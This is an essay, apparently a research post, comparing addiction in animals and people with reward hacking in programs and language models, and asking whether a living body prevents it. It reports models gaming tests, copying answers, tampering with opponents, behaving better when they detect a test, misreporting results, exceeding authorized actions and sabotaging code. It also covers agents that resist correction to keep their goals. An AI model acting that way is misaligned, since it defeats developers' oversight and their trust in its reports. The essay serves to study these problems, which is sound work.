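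One circuit got a near-perfect score even though its output was unsteady. It had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an antenna, and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals were stable for that long.

The hack was possible because the circuit used the kind of stray physical influence that a digital chip suppresses. Kiefer could fairly reply that the circuit had no motivation, and that a conventional program did the selecting. The circuit is a stronger objection to Heylighen, who relies on selection to weed out reward hacking. Here selection favoured the hack, because a measured score decided which circuits survived. But natural selection acts on reproduction itself, so the comparison is limited. Neither the claw nor the circuit had a body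 to keep alive, so they don't test Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument about vulnerable bodies.

### A hack that stopped paying

OpenAI researchers trained a program to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. The program first imitated recordings of human players and then earned rewards for obtaining useful items. A glitch let it make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the program couldn't use it. If the program got a crafting table this way, it couldn't make a pickaxe and missed all the rewards that required one.

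A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make basic tools, didn't fall into this trap. According to Dharna and colleagues, a program that has learned to reach the later rewards often enough will abandon the glitch if it rediscovers it. Suppose a fake table earns 1, while a real one earns 1 and makes another 8 possible. A program that never gets beyond the table gains nothing extra from a real one. Once it collects the 8 in a quarter of its attempts, a real table is worth 3 on average.

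A program trained by reward can therefore give up a hack for a larger reward, so Kiefer's argument has to be about hacks that bring the most reward.

### How training teaches a language model to hack

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text. Many then go through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose a model hacks with probability *p*, and a number θ measures its leaning towards hacking, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>). In a basic version of the method, the average change in θ after each attempt is

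$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{hack}} - R_{\text{honest}})$$

Here α is the learning rate, and the two *R*s are the average rewards for hacking and for honest work. If a hack earns 1 and honest work earns 0.5, θ rises by about 0.005α when the model hacks 1% of the time and by 0.125α when it hacks half the time. Training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries, and it reinforces a rare hack much more slowly than one the model already uses fairly often.

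Africa and Ting used a method of this kind on their self-grading models. When the grade was the reward, one model overrated its summaries by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an outside score set the reward, it still overrated them by about 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward removed about 40% of the inflation, and the rest was overconfidence that the reward had not caused. Inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive.

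In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported training a model in some of the company's real training environments for coding after teaching it about possible hacks through specially written documents or instructions. In the equation, this teaching amounts to raising *p* at the start. The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked on code, including the code for the study itself. Later safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but those tests reveal little about how it would behave when working on code.

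### Hacking without a reward

Released models still reward hack, even though a company normally fixes a model's weights before releasing it. From then on, α is zero and no reward reaches the model while people use it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects and ran each model three times on each task. Gui removed the solutions from everything the models could reach and blocked the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after a legitimate attempt had stalled, and mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui calls this a shortcut learned in training environments where the answer was available.

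That explanation is plausible, since all the models had the same tools and instructions and differed mainly in how their developers had trained them. But Gui studied the models only after their training. The tasks were also deliberately hard, so we can't infer from the results how often these models hack in everyday use.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted hacks in text-based games so that software could detect automatically when a model used one. They tested 12 models in runs of three games and counted the runs with at least one hack:

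| Planted hack | Average of 12 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a hidden file with the answer | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Exploiting a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Editing what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

None of these models has a living body, so the lack of one can't explain why some hacked and others didn't. How often a model hacked also depended on the type of hack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug least often of the 12 models, but it edited what its opponent read far more often than any other.

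### Is repeated hacking an addiction?

Roth and colleagues also let models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, in runs of ten games with the earlier games still in memory. Two models never hacked in this setting. Three others, which played 20 runs each, often needed several games to find the file with the answer. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again, and Roth and colleagues call this hacking "addictive".

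A language model works from its context, the text available to it, which here included everything it had done in earlier games. After the first hack, the context contained the location of the file, so the second hack took less searching. The model's weights stayed the same, and a new run began with no trace of the old one, whereas in drug addiction what an animal learns outlasts the dose.

Some of the pattern may not depend on the first hack. Suppose a model starts ten of its 20 runs with an approach that leads it to the file in every game, and the other ten with one that never does. It would then hack in half of all games but in every game that follows a hack, even though the first hack didn't cause the later ones. The delay before the first hack suggests that finding the file did matter. A good test would be to tell a model in a fresh run where the file is, without showing it any record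 of having used the file. If it then read the file as often as models do after a first hack, knowing the location would be enough to explain the repetition.

### What makes models hack less

Better tests help prevent reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The first began adding comments that listed impressive skills above simple, unrelated code, and the second copied the list. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model the code without the comments. Changing the reward can also work, as it did when Metoyer added a small penalty for each reset.

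Instructions help less reliably. Roth and colleagues gave five models either the bare rules of a game, an instruction to follow the rules strictly, or an explicit ban on hacking. Hacking fell at each step, but even the ban didn't end it. Anthropic ran a similar comparison on tasks that were impossible to complete, with these results according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the tests:

| Impossible task | Model | Hacked | Hacked when told not to |
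|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction cut the newer model's hacking by about half in one test and by more than two thirds in the other. With the same instruction, the older model hacked slightly less in the first test and more in the second, though the increase may be due to chance.

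Roth and colleagues also tested something closer to the embodiment account by telling some models that their existence depended on winning and that they would be replaced if they failed. This made little difference overall, although the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under pressure. The result is only weak evidence about what a real stake in survival would do, because telling a program it will be replaced doesn't give it a body that can break.

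Making the puzzles harder to solve honestly had a clearer effect. Most models hacked more when Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or made the other puzzles longer. Rats similarly returned to cocaine as sugar required more lever presses.

Newer models often hack less. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tests with deliberate loopholes. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. In one of the tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the test measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

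The low overall rate may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognize tests. Peralice, who calls the results very tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code and exploited weaknesses in a more ordinary coding test.

In a related test, OpenAI measured how often models went beyond what their users had authorized when a task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

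These results count against the idea that only a body can stop an agent from exploiting a loophole. In Peralice's experiment, adding one sentence without changing the loophole stopped Fable 5.2 from exploiting it in most of the runs where it would otherwise have cheated. The model gave up a better score, but no reward was on offer. Kiefer could reply that training taught the model to respond to such sentences. That's probably true, but people also learn from others which temptations to resist.

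### Learning that stops and learning that continues

The most important difference between these models and an addicted animal is when they learn from reward. A drug can keep changing an animal's brain with every dose, but a released model's weights stay the same however often its hacks succeed, so repeating a hack can't produce a growing craving.

Fixed weights also keep a model from unlearning a hack. Olds and Milner's rats soon stopped pressing a lever that no longer delivered current. Gui's models searched for answers to copy and found none, but they would start the same search again the next day. If a model hacks 30% of the time on some kind of task, it will keep hacking about 30% of the time in fresh sessions with the same instructions, whether or not it gains anything.

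Addiction is therefore better compared to a model in training, when each successful hack makes the next one more likely. But the developer decides when the model learns, while someone trying heroin for the first time can't stop the brain from learning before the dose wears off. In 2026 Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks after safety incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

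The boundary between training and use isn't always sharp, because developers can train later models on records of what earlier ones did. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence which data is chosen for future training, even if the grades no longer directly affected its reward.

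## What protects animals, and whether it takes a body

Some of the animals and people in the earlier sections kept pursuing a reward that harmed them, while others stopped or never started. They all had living bodies, so having one can't explain the difference. The main cases, with two kinds of program for comparison, are:

| Case | What the agent exploited | Who built the exploit | Alternatives | Share that persisted | What ended or prevented it |
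|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry rats with electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle | Brain's reward circuits | Experimenters | Food, in the same short session | 6 of 10 neglected food | In another experiment, food all day |
| Mice pressing for light to dopamine neurons | Dopamine neurons | Experimenters | None in the box | 23 of 34, despite shocks | Shocks, for 10 mice |
| Rats offered cocaine or saccharin | Dopamine system | Experimenters | A sweet drink | About 6% did not prefer saccharin | The sweet drink |
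| Woman with a thalamic electrode | Implant for pain | Doctors | Food, rest, family | A single patient | Family limits, briefly |
| Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists | Gambling, food and so on, under an altered reward signal | Drug makers and doctors | Ordinary life | 15.4% had signs of a disorder | Probably, stopping the drug |
| US soldiers addicted in Vietnam | Opioid receptors | Heroin makers and sellers | Few there, more at home | About 5% were addicted again within a year | Going home, price, fear, disapproval |
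| Smokers | Nicotine receptors | Tobacco growers and sellers | Ordinary life | 67.5% of users became dependent | Most quit, half within 26 years |
| Programs that could reset their needs | Measure of their needs | A researcher | The goal of the maze | 19 of 20 runs failed the task | A penalty of 0.1 per reset |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in one test | Loophole in the test | Testers | Honest work | 34% of runs | A line about the test cut this to 7% |

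The shares measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the cases. The last column is more useful, because it suggests that how hard a reward is to get, the alternatives and the surroundings all matter a great deal, and that some of the same remedies work on programs.

### Why proxies fail

John and colleagues' general theory of proxy failure helps explain what a protection has to do. In their theory, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the residents who brought in rat tails were the agents. In a brain, the regulator is the system that decides which behaviour gets priority, and the agents are representations of possible actions, which compete for that priority. An action that raises dopamine directly tends to win more often.

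A proxy creates pressure towards failure when it has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal equally well. A rat gets both dopamine and food from foraging, but only dopamine from pressing a lever that sends current to its brain. If dopamine determines what the rat does next, it will spend less time foraging and more time pressing the lever unless something counteracts the pressure.

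John and colleagues argue that a regulator usually needs proxies because it can't observe a complicated goal directly, can't foresee every situation, and has to rank its options somehow. A living brain has these limits too. Neither condition for failure involves a body, so the next question is what counteracts the pressure in animals and whether a machine could have the same protection.

### Satiety and competing drives

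Satiety weakens the incentive to pursue a reward as the need for it is met. Similarly, in economics, John and colleagues report that when workers can distort a measure of their performance, the best contract weakens the incentive by tying less pay to that measure, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

A machine's rewards can be bounded too. In one version of Metoyer's game, bounded rewards kept programs from repeating a trick that an uncapped bonus encouraged. But satiety protects an agent only while the signal of fullness is accurate and still affects the reward. A full stomach hardly changed how much rats valued hypothalamic stimulation, and in the set-point model, cocaine raises the level that counts as enough.

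Competing drives protect an animal by giving it something else to want. Most rats chose saccharin over cocaine, and company over heroin or methamphetamine. A programmer can easily give a machine several goals too, but how the machine combines them matters. Some of Metoyer's programs kept serving one need and neglected the other two. Their learning algorithm received only the total reward from all three needs.

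### Several decision systems instead of one

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) call diversity among the brain's decision systems "a central defense" against failures such as drug abuse. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, each with its own built-in behaviour. Other circuits learn more flexible goals, and the striatum, which helps select actions, settles conflicts between them somewhat like a parliament. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but pursuing them together works better than pursuing any one to excess. On this view, an addicted brain gets stuck on one goal.

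Suppose five systems in the brain each score two options, eating and taking a drug. Eating gets 2 points from every system, while the drug gets 50 from one and 0 from the rest. If the brain adds up the scores, the drug wins by 50 to 10. If the systems take turns choosing, the drug wins one turn in five, and if they vote, it never wins.

Having several independent systems that take turns controlling behavior may not protect an animal when food is available only briefly. Suppose a rat needs 333 food pellets a day and its feeding circuit controls its behavior a fifth of the time. If food is available all day, the rat has to press about once every 52 seconds while that circuit is in control. If food is available for only half an hour, the circuit is in control for six minutes, and the rat has to press almost once a second. It could therefore lose weight under a schedule like Routtenberg and Lindy's.

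John and colleagues accept that diversity can make proxy failure less likely or slow it down, but they doubt that it removes the risk. If a system's choices are consistent, one can describe them as maximizing a single number, however many proxies went into it, and an agent can still exploit that number. Diversity helps more when the systems can disagree. John and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning programs with several separate goals did better in changing environments and explored more without explicit instructions to do so.

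*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* offers a related hypothesis, which it says still needs testing, about why people reward hack all the time but not "literally to death". In its example, Alice wants to feel successful, so she is tempted to apply only to a university that is sure to accept her. But she also wants her friend to think she is successful, and the guilt of looking like a loser may push her to apply to a better one. Her own feeling and her friend's opinion are both imperfect measures of success, and the conflict between them brings her closer to actual success.

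Separate decision systems may protect an animal less well against drugs and electrodes than against ordinary temptations. Shizgal and Conover's rats seemed to convert different rewards into a common currency, and electrical current in the hypothalamus apparently acted on that currency directly. If so, a drug or an electrode that acts on it doesn't have to influence each system separately. An engineer could avoid this weakness by keeping a machine's systems separate, and Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommend building diverse AI systems with different objectives. But nobody has shown that an animal with more independent decision systems is less likely to become addicted.

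### Price, delay and the risk of being caught

Holton and Berridge (2014) describe anaesthetists and airline pilots whose employers caught them using drugs. They must pass frequent random tests or lose their jobs, and they are remarkably good at quitting. If the employer tests on 5% of days, a daily user has less than a 5% chance of avoiding detection for 60 days. Pilots have unusually good jobs to lose, so the same tests might work less well on someone who is unemployed.

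Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, helps explain why such rules work. He argues that the brain chooses a drug by the same process as anything else, and that addiction differs in that the preference is temporary. This preference may arise because people overvalue whatever is close in time, or because a drug or strong emotion briefly makes a reward more powerful. People also partly fail to anticipate their future appetites. A sober pilot can agree to random tests to deter later drinking, much as someone might take disulfiram in the morning so that alcohol will make them ill.

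A penalty or delay can discourage an exploit even in a system without a living body. A small penalty, for example, stopped Metoyer's programs from relying on the reset. An engineer can also make the exploit inaccessible, as the law tries to do with heroin.

### Values that reward has already shaped

Many people who could get heroin never try it, and surveys of users leave them out. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) offers an explanation for why they never try it, which also applies to machines. He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, but doesn't automatically make the agent care about reward.

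Turner imagines training a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably attending to the rubbish when it is rewarded, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward. If it pressed the button, it would be trained to press it again and would stop clearing up rubbish. A robot that has come to value clean rooms has no reason to want that. Turner thinks people usually avoid directly stimulating their own reward systems for the same reason. They have learned through reward to care about things such as dogs, and they don't want to become people who care about the stimulation instead.

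Textbook proofs that a learner finds the policy with the most reward seem to contradict Turner. He replies that these proofs assume the learner explores every action. The high value of a drug on the other side of the world would then spread back through each step of the journey until the learner set off to get it. Real learners don't explore every action, and one that did would soon try something fatal. So a person may never take the dose that would have reinforced the habit.

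Turner concedes that some people care strongly about reward and that many care about it a little. He expects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza they didn't enjoy. His argument also depends on the order of events, because an agent that presses the button by accident early in training may learn to press it again. He therefore advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib. Metoyer's programs could press the button from the start, and most never learned the task.

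The argument applies mainly to tampering. A coding model whose goal is to pass tests, not to get reward, could still write code that passes them by a trick. Turner also says he had not yet analysed how starting from a trained language model would change the argument. Such a model has learned about rewards from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that this training can strengthen.

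In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes a mechanism that could make people refuse a drug even though it would be rewarding. In many reinforcement learners, a fixed reward function scores what has just happened, while a learned value function predicts how good a plan would be. The agent uses the value function to choose a plan, and the reward function corrects the value function only after the agent has acted. A person who has seen what heroin does to people can therefore assign a low value to taking it and refuse, even though the drug would produce a high reward.

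This protection may weaken quickly once someone tries the drug. Suppose a woman gives heroin a value of −5, a dose has a reward of 10, and each dose moves her estimate a fifth of the way toward that reward. Her estimate rises to −2 after one dose and to 0.4 after the second, so the drug now looks attractive. A real person would also learn from the harm that followed, but the harm often comes much later than the reward.

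Byrnes adds that some people go further and change their own reward function to match their values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effects. This looks admirable from the person's side. But when an agent edits the reward function a programmer wrote for it, the programmer loses control of the agent and has more trouble predicting what it will try to do.

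Everitt and colleagues show how to build a machine that judges its plans this way. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it expects to receive, including any that come from a reward function it has altered. In their alternative, the agent at time *k* scores every future state *S* with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

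Here Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, and its subscript gives the time when they apply. If the agent currently values diamonds, a future in which it has been altered to enjoy rocks scores well only if that future contains diamonds.

The agent also has to predict what it will do after its reward function changes. Its designers can make it account for how its new aims will change its actions, or make it plan as if it will keep its present aims.

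Suppose a man in pain can take heroin. The relief is worth 2 to him now, but he would become addicted and spend ten days using heroin instead of doing work that he now values at 1 a day. Under the first design, he counts both effects, gets a total of −8, and refuses. Under the second, he assumes that he will go back to work, counts only the relief, and accepts. So only the first design protects against addiction, though the second does remove any reason to seek a change in one's own reward function.

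The first design has a serious drawback, because the foresight that keeps a person off heroin could also make a machine resist correction. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds but starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. A user can correct the fault if the agent passes by. An agent of the first design avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one of the second design lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds.

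Both designs also rest on assumptions that may fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might have a reason to change it to gain their trust. Judging plans by the current reward function also doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information, a problem that Everitt and colleagues treat separately.

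Still, they provide pseudocode for such agents, so this kind of protection doesn't need a living body. Such an agent also has grounds for refusing to tamper with its reward function, which Kiefer said a pure reinforcement learner could never have. He could fairly answer that protecting a current goal is the opposite of revising it, but many people who refuse heroin are also protecting what they already value.

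### Social rules

Some people, known as "chippers", use heroin for years without becoming addicted. According to Harvard Magazine's *Deep Cravings* (2000), the researcher Norman Zinberg found that they had developed rituals and strategies that kept their use stable. Controlled use is therefore possible, but we can't infer from chippers how many people could manage it, because users who lose control no longer count as chippers.

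Byrnes thinks most people have an innate drive to fit in and to follow norms for their own sake. When they see someone waiting in a queue, they learn what queuing leads to and also pick up a sense that one ought to queue, whereas someone without the drive learns only what it leads to. People could learn a rule against injecting drugs in the same way, and follow it even when nobody is watching.

Language models can partly acquire this protection from human writing, and Byrnes thinks today's models get much of their apparent kindness that way. He expects powerful agents trained mainly by trial and error to lack it, because nobody yet knows how the human brain makes norms rewarding. Engineers may be able to build a real drive to follow norms once they learn how. Norms can also encourage drug use, as when everyone at a party is drinking.

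### Natural selection

Evolution can remove some vulnerabilities from a population. Ainslie cites a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, but he points out that such corrections take generations.

Natural selection would spread a protective gene slowly. If carriers leave 2% more descendants than other people, the gene needs roughly 230 generations to spread from 1% of the population to half, or almost 6,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bayer introduced heroin in 1898, about five generations ago. In that time, the gene would have spread from 1% of the population to about 1.1%.

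John and colleagues describe a similar check in business. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, the staff may keep their calls too short to sell anything. The firm then loses money, which gives its managers a reason to fix the measure. If they don't, the firm may go bankrupt. The market therefore limits how far the measure can fail, but only after some damage to the firm.

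Developers can select among models much faster than evolution selects among animals, by withdrawing a model that cheats and training another. This doesn't require living bodies either. But developers select models by tests, and a model that can detect a test may pass it and then cheat elsewhere. Evolution has an advantage here, because an animal can't fake the number of descendants it leaves.

### People made the drugs themselves

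The objection that an experimenter built the exploit applies to the rats' electrodes, but less easily to drugs. Wadley (2016) reports that people in essentially all societies use psychoactive drugs, and people themselves learned to ferment, distil and purify them.

John and colleagues' theory explains why this should happen. Rewarding a proxy encourages a search for ways to raise it, including ways that didn't exist before. In Hanoi, the bounty made breeding rats worthwhile. Similarly, people who enjoyed the effects of alcohol had a reason to make it stronger, and so did sellers once customers would pay for it.

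The objection still partly applies to individual users, since most of them buy a drug that someone else invented. But it would also apply to coding models that exploit faulty tests.

### Calling addiction a malfunction

Another objection is that addiction is a brain malfunction, while a machine that hacks its reward is working as designed. Kiefer draws roughly this contrast. But to call any behavior a malfunction, we have to compare it with what the system is supposed to do.

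John and colleagues quote a critic's remark that from the point of view of the dopamine system, addiction is a success. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that an addict's drug use by definition reflects the addict's preferences, which would mean that nothing has failed. Ainslie's test for addiction is whether the preference is temporary, so a lasting preference for a drug wouldn't count.

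The same choice arises for a model that rewrites a test so that its code passes. The model is working correctly by the rule that trained it, but it has failed at what the programmer wanted. People and machines seem to differ here only if we judge people by the purpose of their reward system and machines by the mechanism of theirs. If we judge the heroin user and the model by the same standard, whether purpose or mechanism, we reach the same verdict on both.

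### Are drugs too new?

A third objection is that addiction arises because drugs are new. In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, Nesse and Berridge (1997) argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are evolutionarily new, and that they bypass the brain's usual information processing and falsely signal that the user's fitness has improved. The addiction researcher Keith Humphreys makes the same point in *Why our brains are wired for addiction* (Williams, 2025), calling the result "an old brain in a new environment".

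Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, disagree, arguing that people and their ancestors have lived with mind-altering plants for millions of years. They point to adaptations in mammals that break down such substances. Both sides may be partly right, since an animal that is well adapted to chewing a leaf can still be badly adapted to injecting a purified chemical. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) argues, much as Nesse and Berridge do, that fermentation, distillation and purification developed faster than people could evolve defences.

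If novelty is the cause, animals and machines have the same problem, which engineers call distribution shift: a system meets situations unlike those that shaped it. John and colleagues compare the environment in which a species evolved with the one in which an AI system was trained. Each covers only a limited set of situations, and a proxy that worked in all of them can fail in a new one.

The objection is still a good reason to expect animals to do better than machines in familiar conditions, because evolution has had far longer to find and remove their weaknesses. But that protection comes from long testing in similar conditions, so a living body doesn't have it when it meets something new. If Sullivan and Hagen are right that exposure to drugs is ancient, novelty explains less of addiction, and addiction is stronger evidence against the embodiment account.

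### Sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

If a living body were enough to prevent reward hacking, no animal or person would do it. The rats that starved themselves and the woman who used her stimulator all day count against that claim if we judge them by health. One clear failure refutes it, even though some animals gave up a drug.

Some machines have passed up hacks that were open to them, which counts against the claim that resisting a hack takes a living body. Some programs did not use the reset once it carried a small penalty, and Fable 5.2 did not use the loophole in some runs. These cases don't show that a machine can revise its deepest goals for reasons of its own, the ability that matters most to Kiefer. It is also unclear whether people who recover from addiction revise their goals in this way.

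Even if a body is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent reward hacking, having one could still make it rarer. Testing this would require comparing rates, but researchers don't yet have a common measure. Pascoli and colleagues measured how much shocks reduced a mouse's intake, the smoking survey counted people who had ever been dependent, and tests of language models usually count separate runs. The choice of measure can change the result a great deal. A model that cheats in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of cheating at least once in 20 independent runs.

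The exploits also differ in strength. Experimenters aimed electrodes at the most rewarding sites they could find, while people testing AI models often plant loopholes that a model may never notice. A fair comparison would give animals and programs the same kind of task with and without an exploit, and let both learn long enough to find it. It would then measure how much of the task's real purpose each gave up, and how that changed as the penalty for using the exploit increased. Even then, researchers would have to decide what penalty for a program is equivalent to an electric shock for a mouse.
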